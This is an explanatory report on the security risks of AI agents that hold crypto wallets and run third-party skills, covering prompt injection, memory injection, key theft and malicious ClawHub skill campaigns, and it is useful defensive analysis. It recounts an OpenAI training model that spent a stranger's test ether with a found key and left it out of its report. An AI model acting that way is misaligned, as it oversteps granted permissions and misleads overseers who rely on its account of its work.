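# Security Risks of AI Agents That Hold Crypto Wallets and Run Third-Party Skills

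## Agents, wallets, keys and skills

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as reading mail, searching the web and running commands. A wallet-connected agent can also get cryptocurrency payments signed, either with a key it holds or through another service that signs at its request. Many such agents also run skills, which are installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that anyone can write and publish. An agent with skills installed can therefore spend its owner's money while following instructions written by strangers.

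Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, introduced the skill format in October 2025. OpenClaw, an open-source agent involved in many of the known incidents, appeared a month later. Crypto wallets are older, and much of the risk comes from how they work.

### How a wallet moves money

Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Ethereum is one of the largest blockchain networks. Its developer page *Ethereum accounts* explains that owners hold private keys rather than the cryptocurrency itself, which stays on the ledger. A private key is the secret number used to sign an account's transactions. On Ethereum, it is 64 hexadecimal characters long. Software computes a public key from the private key, and then computes an address, which works like an account number, from the public key. These calculations cannot be reversed, so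 an owner can publish the address without revealing the private key.

When Alice sends five ether, Ethereum's currency, to Bob, her software writes a transaction with the recipient, the amount and a running number, then signs it with her private key. The network's computers check that the signature matches Alice's address and update the ledger. If Eve broadcasts a request to move five ether from Alice's account to her own, the network rejects it because Eve can't produce Alice's signature. Eve also can't reuse one of Alice's old payments, because the network accepts each running number only once. These checks can't establish whether Alice wanted a payment, only that someone used her key to sign it.

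A wallet is an application for using an account and is separate from the account itself. Ethereum's introduction for newcomers, *Holding the keys to your digital future*, points out that users can switch wallet providers whenever they like. For the same reason, a thief can use a copied key in any wallet software on any computer. Most wallets also give the owner a recovery phrase, usually 12 or 24 words, from which software can regenerate the private keys if a device is lost or broken. One phrase commonly generates the keys to several accounts, so a leaked phrase can do more damage than a leaked key. Changing the wallet's password afterwards does not help, because the password only locks the copy on the owner's device.

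Ethereum also has contract accounts, which have no private key. Code stored on the network controls them and can hold and send money according to whatever rules its author wrote. Most tokens, meaning assets other than the network's own currency, are contracts too. They include stablecoins, whose issuers aim to keep each unit worth one dollar. To trade tokens through an exchange contract, an owner usually first signs a token allowance, which lets that contract take a given token from the wallet up to a set amount. The contract can then take the token without another signature until it has used up the amount or the owner cancels the permission. Applications often request a practically unlimited allowance to spare the user repeated approvals, so a single mistaken signature can let a contract empty the wallet of that token days later.

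Mistakes are also hard to undo. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warns that cryptocurrency payments typically are not reversible and that the payer usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Card companies run a dispute process, which is possible because they keep the accounts and can correct them, whereas no single company can overrule a blockchain's ledger. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, and an exchange can hold a thief's deposit if someone alerts it in time, but an owner would be unwise to count on either. Nearly all the useful protection for a wallet-connected agent therefore has to come before a transaction is signed.

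### How an agent decides what to do

A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions by running the model in a loop. Each time, the software gives the model its standing instructions, the owner's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of any earlier steps. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open this page" or "send this payment". If the model produces a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again.

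An owner might ask an agent to pay this month's invoice from a data supplier. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the invoice, finds an amount and a payment address, calls the payment tool and reports back. The agent takes the address from a document that someone other than the owner wrote.

All of this material sits in one context window, the text that the model can consider at once. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts this with how database programs handle user input. A well-written program sends commands and user-typed values through separate channels, so the database never treats a value as part of a command. A language model has only one channel, so it processes the owner's request and a sentence in a stranger's invoice in the same way, as text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in something the agent will read, and the agent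 treats it as an instruction. Developers train models to give more weight to the owner's words, which makes such attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out. When OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced its present name in January 2026, he reminded users that prompt injection was still unsolved across the industry.

### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes what it does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on their form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and other files such as templates.

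An agent loads skills in stages so that it can have many installed without filling its context window. At startup it reads only their names and descriptions, which take up about 100 tokens per skill. (Tokens here are the fragments of text that models process, not crypto tokens.) When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the skill's full instructions, and it opens the remaining files only as needed. The skill's author writes the description that the model uses to decide whether the skill matches the task.

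A skill for trading cryptocurrency might explain in SKILL.md how to compare prices and prepare a trade, and include a script that contacts an exchange. The written instructions have an effect only if the model reads and acts on them. The script runs on the computer like any other program, and Li and colleagues note that its source code does not enter the context window when it runs, so the agent receives the output without seeing the code that produced it. A model that would refuse a suspicious written instruction may therefore run a script that does the same thing. On many installations, the script also has ambient authority, meaning all the rights of the process that runs it.

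Skills differ from servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an earlier standard for connecting agents to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025), MCP gives the model access to data and tools, while a skill teaches it what to do with them. For security, it matters more that an MCP server is a separate program, on the same computer or a remote one, that offers the agent a defined set of tools with defined inputs. Under the protocol's design principles, a server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation. An MCP server can act as a wallet's signer, the component that holds the key and produces signatures, so that the agent can request a payment without seeing the key.

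That separation offers only limited protection. MCP servers can run locally with the user's own access rights, and users typically install them straight from public code repositories that nobody is required to review. Any text a server returns also enters the context window with everything else.

An ordinary software package, such as a library that a programmer downloads, contains code that determines what the package does when another program calls it. A skill's prose determines much less about what an agent will do, because that also depends on the model, the user's request and whatever else the agent has read. Someone who inspects a skill before installing it can see its contents, as Li and colleagues observe, but not every behaviour those contents will cause.

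### OpenClaw, ClawHub and their neighbours

Anthropic released the skill format as an open standard in December 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, according to Li and colleagues. The most relevant to this report is OpenClaw, which runs on a machine the owner chooses, often a personal computer, and receives instructions through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, people use it to send email, manage calendars and check in for flights. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent that becomes wallet-connected when its owner gives it a key or a payment tool, often through a skill.

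Steinberger started the program in November 2025 as a weekend project to relay WhatsApp messages, and it soon became known as Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude. According to OpenClaw's own chronicle, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. By then it had more than 100,000 stars, which developers use to bookmark projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The quick renaming gave attackers several names to impersonate, as Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* noted at the time. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that OpenClaw would continue in a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's support. Version 2.0 came out at the end of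 August.

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry, where users search for and install skills. It keeps each skill's past versions and ranks search results partly by stars and download counts. Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old can publish a skill, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation, though the registry also runs automated scans and lets users report skills. OpenClaw's *Skills* guide tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

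Two other systems, ElizaOS and Bankr, recur in the incidents. ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents, with plugins that connect them to social media and blockchains. Developers who want an ElizaOS agent to trade typically put a private key in its settings. Bankr is a service that trades cryptocurrency on written commands, including public social media posts. It sets up users' wallets and arranges the signing, so they can move money without handling a key.

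### What the agents pay for

Trading is the most obvious of several uses for an agent's wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes agents that buy data, computing services or access to another company's software, agents that carry out trades in decentralised finance (lending and exchange services that run as contracts on a blockchain), and agents that manage an organisation's cash. One payment system, x402 from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay in stablecoins for a digital service as part of an ordinary web request. Gong expects decentralised finance to be the first testing ground because a blockchain already accepts transactions from an address that software controls, while a bank must first identify its customer and open an account.

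It is much less clear how many agents can spend money this way. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75 percent of UK financial firms said they were using AI. That figure covers all kinds of AI, including customer service and risk analysis, and the survey found that only a small share of uses were fully autonomous. It shows that finance is receptive to automation, but it doesn't measure how many firms or people have connected an agent to a wallet.

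Gong's definition of a financial agent is more useful here than the survey's. It excludes even a sophisticated chatbot if the chatbot cannot create an obligation, but it may include a simple script with authority over a wallet. This fits the risk, because a poorly designed agent with a funded wallet can lose more money than a highly capable agent that has no wallet.

### One payment, lost in two ways

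Imagine Maria runs a small research business. Her agent has access to an account holding $2,000 in stablecoins and pays a market data supplier $40 a month.

In the first version of the story, Maria's private key sits in a file on the computer where the agent runs. She installs a skill advertised as a way to tidy her invoices. When the agent runs the skill's script, the script pays the $40 correctly, but it also copies the key and sends it to the skill's author. That night the author loads the key into a wallet on another computer and transfers the remaining $1,960. This is an example of key disclosure, in which an attacker obtains a private key or another credential, meaning any secret that grants access. The second transfer didn't involve Maria's agent, so switching the agent off by then would not have prevented it. She could have protected the money only by moving it to an account with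 a new key before the thief transferred it.

In the second version, a separate signer holds the key, and the agent can request payments but cannot read the key. This month, an attacker has planted a sentence on the supplier's invoice page saying that the company has changed its address and customers must settle a balance of $2,000. The agent treats this as part of its task and asks the signer for the payment, and the signer signs because it has no rule against it. This is unauthorised signing, in which the key stays secret but is used to sign a payment its owner did not want. Replacing the key would not help Maria, because the agent could misuse the new one just as easily. A spending policy, a set of rules enforced outside the model, could have stopped the payment by capping the amount or by allowing only the supplier's old address. The same policy in Maria's signer would not have helped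 in the first version, because the thief signed on a different machine.

Both thefts appear on the ledger as validly signed transfers out of Maria's account, so anyone who wants to know which one happened has to examine the agent's records and the computer it ran on.

Some cases are borderline. If an attacker steals the password Maria's agent uses to log in to the signer, the private key itself has not leaked, but the attacker can request payments at will. This still counts as key disclosure because a credential has leaked, and Maria can end it by cancelling the password. If the planted sentence causes the agent to request a token allowance for the attacker's contract, that is unauthorised signing, even though no money moves at first. Even if Maria shuts down the agent that same evening, she could still lose the $2,000 a week later unless she also cancels the allowance.

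## What an installed skill is able to do

A skill that shows token prices needs little more than access to a website that publishes them. On many self-hosted agents, it can also open the owner's files, read stored credentials and request payments. This follows from an old way of granting access on computers, which security researchers call ambient authority.

### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its example is opening a file on a Unix computer. A program names the file, and the system checks whether the user account running the program may read it. The program presents no credential for that particular file. The paper compares this to a world in which doors have no keys and open for the right people. If a skill's script runs under a user's account, it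 can open any file that user can, including files unrelated to the skill.

The same arrangement makes legitimate programs easier to trick. Miller and colleagues retell the story of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a billing file. A user told it to save its debugging notes to that file, and it overwrote the bills. Security researchers call a program that is tricked into misusing its permissions a confused deputy. An agent that can request payments can be tricked in the same way whenever a skill or an invoice supplies the recipient.

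According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), many agents run skills directly on the user's computer, where a skill inherits all the permissions of the host process, with no separate approval for each credential. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates this a critical threat in its analysis of OpenClaw. Running the agent on a rented server doesn't remove the problem, because cloud-hosted agents often inherit credentials, network access and the right to run commands from their environment, according to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026). It does keep the agent away from the files on the owner's laptop.

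### What a token-price skill could reach

Suppose Maria runs OpenClaw on her everyday laptop, without a sandbox, and installs a skill advertised as showing token prices in her chat. The skill contains a page of instructions and a script that fetches the prices.

The script might first read its environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts. Developers often keep API keys there. When an owner enters an API key for a particular skill, OpenClaw places it in the environment of the host process until the agent's run ends. Programs normally pass their environment to any program they start, so the price script could receive a key that Maria entered for her trading skill unless the software removes it first. Li and colleagues point out that reading a variable leaves no trace in records of file access.

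Skills can also find secrets in configuration files. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes installations from early 2026 that kept the keys to every connected service in one unencrypted file. Every skill could read it, and deleted keys remained in backup copies. OpenClaw has since added support for a separate secrets file, and it removes plain API keys from an older credentials file when it finds them. It still tells owners to assume that anything in its data folder may contain secrets. The folder includes transcripts of private messages and tool output, so a recovery phrase that Maria once pasted into the chat may still be there.

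Her browser wallet is exposed too, even if she never connected it to the agent. Browser wallets usually store their keys encrypted in the browser's folder, which belongs to the same user account. A thief who copies the folder still needs the wallet's password, but can take as long as they like to try to guess it, or look for it among the passwords saved in the browser. Li and colleagues report that attackers in one campaign on ClawHub collected both saved passwords and wallet data.

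The script needs the internet to fetch prices, and it can use the same access to send out whatever it has found.

A skill can also affect the agent after the skill has finished running, because OpenClaw keeps a memory that it consults in later sessions. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* warned that this memory held web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills without marking which to trust, and that skills could write to it directly. The price skill could leave a false note that Maria's data supplier has a new payment address, and the note would remain after the skill was uninstalled. Planting false history to steer an agent's later actions is called memory injection.

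Finally, a skill could misuse the signing tool. Its instructions might include paying a small fee for better price data, and the agent might treat the fee as part of the job. If the skill's script can read the signer's login token, it could request the payment itself without going through the agent.

Li and colleagues call the mismatch between what an owner approves and what a skill can do the consent gap. Maria thinks she is approving only the action the skill declares, fetching prices, but she is actually letting it do anything the agent can do, without her knowledge. Her approval lasts into later sessions and still applies if the author rewrites the skill. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated the gap with a skill advertised as a GIF converter, which downloaded and ran ransomware while returning normal results to the agent.

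### How phones and websites limit access

A price app on a phone gets much less access than an installed skill. It has its own storage, which other apps can't normally open, and it must ask before using the camera or reading contacts. The user can grant one permission and refuse the other.

Websites that needed someone's email contacts used to ask for the email password, which gave them access to the whole account. OAuth, a standard for sharing access, replaced the password with a token that allows only certain actions for a limited time. Auth0 argues that OpenClaw's skills need similarly limited access. The company acknowledges that it sells a service that provides this, but the comparison is sound regardless of the product.

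Limited, expiring permissions work less well for payments than for email. An OAuth token can expire because the email provider checks it at every use and can refuse it. A private key has no expiry date and no list of permitted actions, and a blockchain accepts any valid signature made with it. An owner who wants to give a skill a limited right to pay has to put another component between the skill and the key, or move the money to a contract account that enforces limits.

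Li and colleagues describe a more tightly controlled predecessor of skills, the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. These ran on the plugin maker's servers and could perform only the operations in a published list, and OpenAI required a review before publication. Few developers or users adopted them, partly because they were hard to write and couldn't handle complicated procedures. Skills solved both problems by accepting free-form instructions and local scripts, which are much harder to confine.

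Agents could still borrow the permission system used on phones. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes that skills declare the permissions they need, that users approve them, and that the agent's software enforce them at every tool call. Such detailed control remains uncommon. The permissions would also have to be more specific than a typical phone prompt, since Maria would learn nothing useful from a request for "network access" by a skill that obviously needs the internet. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests grants that name the resource, the permitted operation, limits on values, an expiry date and any approval required. The price skill might then be allowed to read prices from one website until the end of the month, but not to request payments.

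### Does one skill endanger the whole balance?

The case for treating every installation as a financial decision rests on three premises:

1. A skill runs with the agent's rights.
2. Those rights include reading a private key or requesting a signature.
3. A signed transfer is usually final.

If all three are true, installing a skill can put everything the agent can spend at risk, even if malicious skills are rare.

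Some agents run skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and connections a program can use, so a skill does not always have the agent's rights. In OpenClaw's standard container sandbox, a script has no network access and cannot change the system's files. Li and colleagues note that a skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's online programming interface, while the same skill can run with the user's full local rights in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now offers isolation as well. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes systems that set tool permissions separately from skills, so the same skill can have different powers in different places.

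According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default and commands run on the host computer without prompting the owner. OpenClaw's security guide describes full command execution as the intended default for personal assistants that their owners trust. However, a diagram elsewhere in OpenClaw's documentation labels the sandbox as the default, so an owner would need to check the settings to know which applies.

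Even with the sandbox on, Maria would have to relax its standard settings so that the price script could fetch prices over the network, and work out for herself how far to relax them. An author may list a skill's tools in its header, but the format doesn't require agents to enforce the list. Claude Code takes it into account, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it. A sandbox around the script also doesn't restrict the skill's written instructions, which can still lead the agent to call a payment tool outside the sandbox.

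A stronger objection to the claim about keys and signatures is that the key can be stored elsewhere. Miller and colleagues explained the principle years before the first cryptocurrency. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use Carol's service but be able to stop him later. If she gives him a key he can copy, she can't reliably take it back. She can instead give him access to a go-between that forwards his requests to Carol, then turn off the forwarding when she wants to stop him. A wallet's private key can also be copied and can't reliably be taken back, so a separate signer acts as the go-between.

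A signer prevents a skill from reading the key, but a skill could still take money if the agent can request signatures. How much it could take depends on the signer's spending policy. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) proposes a stricter design called Skillware, which gives the agent no ambient authority. The agent can call only defined operations whose inputs the software checks, and it pays from a dedicated wallet with a ceiling on network fees, never from a person's main account. A skill that looks up prices therefore need not be able to pay. The fee ceiling does not by itself cap the amount a transfer sends, so the wallet's balance still matters.

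Many owners limit the possible loss by keeping a small balance in the agent's account. If Maria kept only two months of her supplier's fees there, a thief could take at most $80 from it. The limit fails if the account refills automatically from a larger one, because the thief can wait for the next transfer. A small balance also doesn't protect the browser wallet on the same laptop. If the agent runs without a sandbox, a skill may be able to steal from that wallet too, even though the agent was never supposed to spend that money.

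Crypto transfers are usually final, but a stablecoin issuer or an exchange can sometimes freeze stolen money. A thief can avoid a freeze by exchanging stablecoins for ether, which has no issuer, and if the agent works overnight, the thief may have several hours before anyone looks. Trying to recover the money is worthwhile, and more likely to succeed if the theft is large and someone notices it quickly, but it offers little to an owner who discovers a string of small payments at the end of the month.

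The argument therefore applies fully to an agent that runs skills without a sandbox and keeps its key on the same machine. An owner who sandboxes the skills, moves the key off that machine, and caps what the signer will approve faces much less risk.

### When an agent finds someone else's key

Even without a malicious skill, an agent may mistake having a key for having permission to use it, because a blockchain lets anyone with the key spend. OpenAI reported such a case in October 2026. It happened on 26 June, while the company was training an internal model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family.

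The model's task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and get its contracts running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Publishing a contract there requires a network fee in test ether, which has no market value. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company "supplied no funded wallet and gave no permission to spend funds" from any account the model found.

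The model first tried services that give out free test ether, without success. It then wrote a script that generated accounts from public recovery phrases that developers commonly use. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the script checked 362 addresses before the model chose one with enough money. The model used that account's private key to sign the transaction. The account paid the fees for a stranger's contract, but The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* adds that no ether went to another wallet, so "robbed" is a little strong.

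Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes a moment of hesitation from the model's recorded reasoning: "But using public known key/funds ethically?" The reasoning concludes that money accessible with a public phrase was "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia ether was worthless anyway. The model's final report left out the account and the spending. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September, in a review of earlier runs.

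The model had no evidence that the owner had abandoned the account. Somebody had put test ether into it, possibly for an experiment of their own. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the owner remains unidentified, so no one outside can say whether the spending caused any trouble. The model's reasoning is not absurd, since anyone who leaves money behind a public phrase must expect to lose it, and the financial harm was practically nil. The task also allowed the model to publish new contracts if it found no existing ones, which it might have taken as permission to spend the ether. Still, OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its own estimate of harm for the account holder's permission, when it could have reported that it had no funds and stopped. That conclusion seems right, and the same method would have spent real money on Ethereum's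 main network.

The omission may matter more to an owner than the fee does. If the model's output had included the account, its developers could have caught the problem in June. An owner who relies on an agent's summary of its spending would likewise miss anything the summary leaves out.

This was a single case during training, and OpenAI has said that its disclosures do not indicate how often its models misbehave. It is still relevant to ambient authority, because an agent with broad access to a computer may find keys that nobody meant to give it. If Maria's agent were $10 short for the supplier's bill, it could in principle find the key to another of her wallets and pay from that one. A spending policy in the agent's own signer wouldn't stop the payment, because the agent would be signing with a different key.

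OpenAI responded by restricting internet access in similar training runs and extending its monitoring. Maria can't copy the first measure, because an agent needs the internet to pay anyone, but she can keep her other keys off the machine. OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine or container, with its own user account and browser profile, for agents that a company's staff share. The same setup would suit a single owner whose agent handles money.

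## Skills written to steal

The token-price skill that could rob Maria is imaginary, but attackers began publishing hundreds of skills like it on ClawHub at the end of January 2026. Estimates of how common malicious skills are have since ranged from about one in 600 to one in six, largely because researchers counted different things.

### What makes a skill malicious

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a skill malicious if it does something harmful, such as collecting passwords without permission, and its contents indicate that its author intended the harm. A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that someone else could exploit. If a trading skill displays an API key in the chat, its author may only have been careless, but secretly sending the key to a server the author controls is theft.

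Researchers can't observe intent directly, so they look at what a skill hides and where it sends data. Reading a stored key proves little by itself, because many legitimate skills need one to use a service the owner pays for. A legitimate skill can still put the owner at risk if it is vulnerable. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* that a skill that fetches web pages can bring a stranger's planted instructions into the agent's context.

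Some thefts use AI agents as bait without involving a skill. Between April and June 2026, the computer maker HP caught attackers running a website for an AI trading agent that didn't exist. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that visitors instead downloaded Needle Stealer, malware that replaces a browser wallet such as MetaMask with a malicious copy. When the victim types the wallet password to unlock it, the copy sends the password to the attackers.

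This attack used a fake software download, a method attackers have long used to steal from wallets. No agent read any instructions, and a person who had never installed a skill could have fallen for it. The program never passed through a skill registry, so better checks on ClawHub would have made no difference.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026) dates the campaign's first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January, the day Clawdbot was renamed Moltbot. The skill posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Attackers had published 28 malicious skills by 29 January, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). Two days later, an account called hightower6eu began uploading in bulk. It often published the same skill many times under names with different random endings, including 28 copies of a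 supposed automatic updater.

*ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit by the security company Koi of every skill then on the registry, gave the campaign its name on 1 February. Nearly half of the fakes Koi found had a cryptocurrency theme. They included wallet trackers, helpers for the Phantom wallet, Polymarket bots and tools for finding "lost" bitcoin. Others offered to summarise YouTube videos, and 29 had names identical or similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped. The crypto disguise helped the attackers choose their victims, since someone who installs a wallet tracker probably has a wallet.

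The skills looked professional. Antiy found that their documentation, probably written by AI, ran to 500 to 700 lines and explained in detail what each tool could do. A section on prerequisites then listed a supposedly required helper program, often called "openclaw-agent", that was actually malware. The section provided a download link for Windows users and a command for Mac users to copy into the terminal, the window for typing instructions directly to the computer.

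In many cases, the victim's own agent would have relayed the request to install the malware. Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks their agent to check their Gmail. The agent installs a skill, reads that it requires a helper program, and gives the user the link. A person who would ignore that link in an email may well trust it when their assistant presents it as the next step in a task they requested.

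The attackers only had to persuade someone to run a program; they didn't need to exploit a flaw in OpenClaw's code. This also makes a sandbox less useful. If Maria had sandboxed the skill but then pasted the command into her own terminal, the malware would have run outside the sandbox with all her permissions.

On Macs, Koi identified the malware as Atomic Stealer, an infostealer, meaning a program that collects passwords, keys and wallet files from a computer. Its makers rent it to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. Antiy found that it first displayed a fake system window asking for the Mac's password. It could then collect:

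- passwords saved in the browser and in the Mac's own password store;
- data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets;
- Telegram chats and login sessions;
- personal documents, and the keys that developers use to log in to servers.

OpenSourceMalware thought the program was a new strain of a different infostealer, NovaStealer, but listed similar targets, plus exchange API keys and recovery phrases saved in ordinary files. According to Koi, the Windows download could also record keystrokes.

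The infostealer searched the whole computer, including wallets the agent never used, so the key disclosure was much larger than the theft of one agent's key.

Six of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's audit fell outside the main campaign. One, a weather tool called rankaj, fetched the weather but also sent its author the file where OpenClaw kept its service keys. Two Polymarket skills hid a back door in a working search function, which gave the attacker control of the computer when someone used the skill normally. The other three also told users to install a fake helper program and used the same server as the main campaign.

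### How ClawHub responded

ClawHub required only a week-old GitHub account from publishers, and OpenSourceMalware saw no evidence that the registry scanned what they uploaded. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first malicious instruction within minutes, in plain text at the top of a skill. They contacted the registry's administrators several times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026) reports that Steinberger eventually replied that he had too much to do to address the problem.

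The project announced on 3 February that it had removed the skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy still found 60 malicious skills from a single account. Steinberger had also added a way for users to report skills. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it, and each user could have up to 20 active reports at a time. Hiding all 354 skills that OpenSourceMalware attributed to hightower6eu would therefore have taken 1,416 reports from at least 71 people, and one person with a script could upload replacements much faster.

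OpenClaw then went further and arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every published skill. ClawHub now blocks skills that the scan finds malicious, puts warnings on suspicious ones and repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw acknowledged in its announcement that a skill could still pass the scan if its harmful instructions to an agent were written in ordinary language.

Unit 42 (2026), the research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the market-charting site TradingView. They used ClawHavoc's false prerequisite almost unchanged, with a new server and a different infostealer. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

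Attackers have also moved beyond ClawHub. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes an attacker who began publishing supposedly better versions of popular programming skills in July. In late November, 487 public code repositories still contained the malware.

### Stealing without an installer

Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) describes a quieter skill, advertised as a way to back up and synchronise important files. Once installed, it continuously searched OpenClaw's workspace, including the memory and tools folders, for files that held private keys, and sent their contents to the attacker. The skill could already read these files with the agent's ambient authority, so the owner didn't have to download a helper program or paste a command.

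A backup tool is a good disguise for a skill written to steal, because users expect it to read files and send copies elsewhere. The main visible difference between the fake and an honest tool is where the copies go.

The two kinds of theft call for different precautions. Maria could have avoided ClawHavoc by refusing to install extra software for a skill, but that would not have protected her from the backup skill. Moving the agent's key to a separate signer would have left no key file for the backup skill to find, though the browser wallet would still have been exposed to ClawHavoc's infostealer.

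Unencrypted key files are especially useful to a thief. Bitdefender notes that some skills for the Solana blockchain are designed to read the wallet's private key from an unencrypted file. Unit 42 found a group of Polymarket skills that sent private keys to the skills' author through Telegram.

A skill can also take money without taking a key. Unit 42 describes one called letssendit, which told agents to pool SOL, Solana's currency, in the operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator could buy the token at its lowest price before giving any to the agents, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. The agents sent the SOL themselves, so their keys stayed secret. Whether this was unauthorised signing depends on what each owner had agreed to. Some may have wanted to join the pool without understanding how the operator would profit.

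### How common are malicious skills?

Besides the companies that investigated ClawHavoc, several groups have surveyed registries more broadly. *ClawdPwned* assessed ClawHub's skills against the security organisation OWASP's standard list of security risks in language-model applications. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February, including deleted ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two other registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, before ClawHavoc began.

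| Source | When and where | Skills examined | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | December 2025, skills.rest and SkillsMP | 31,132 | 26.1% | Skills with at least one weakness, whether deliberate or careless |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Same collection | 31,132 | 5.2% | Skills with patterns that suggest malice |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | January 2026, skills.rest and SkillsMP | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Skills that researchers ran, reviewed and confirmed as malicious |
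| Koi | About 1 February 2026, ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Malicious skills, 335 of them from one campaign |
| Koi, update | 16 February 2026, ClawHub | More than 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) | Running total of malicious skills found |
| OpenSourceMalware | Up to 3 February 2026, ClawHub | No total given | 386 | Skills from seven suspect accounts, including a few marked as not malicious |
| Antiy | Up to 5 February 2026, ClawHub | No matching total | 1,184 | Malicious packages ever uploaded, including deleted ones |
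| Bitdefender | First week of February 2026, OpenClaw skills | No total given | About 17% | Skills that showed malicious behaviour |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Up to 3 February 2026, ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | Skills confirmed as malicious by hand |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026, ClawHub | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) | Skills judged likely to be malicious |

*Agent Skills in the Wild* and *Do Not Mention This to the User* share several authors and used the same two registries a month apart, but they reported malicious skill rates of 5.2 percent and 0.16 percent, respectively. Most of this more than thirtyfold difference comes from how the researchers decided that a skill was malicious.

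*Agent Skills in the Wild* used purpose-built software to search skills for 14 kinds of risky pattern. The 5.2 percent are skills with at least one pattern the researchers rated as severe, such as disguised code or the collection of credentials. The researchers did not check the intent of each skill's author. The broader 26.1 percent also includes skills with mistakes such as asking for more permissions than necessary. Legitimate security-testing skills often matched a pattern because they do many of the things an attacker does.

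*Do Not Mention This to the User* began with a similar search, which flagged 4,287 skills. The researchers then ran those skills in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials and watched for suspicious behaviour, such as sending the credentials out. This left 762 skills to review by hand. They confirmed 157 as malicious, fewer than 4 percent of those the search had flagged.

The count of 157 malicious skills is probably too low. Each test run could last only 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before doing harm could have passed. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern. But even a large undercount would not make 5.2 percent a reliable estimate of the share of skills that are malicious.

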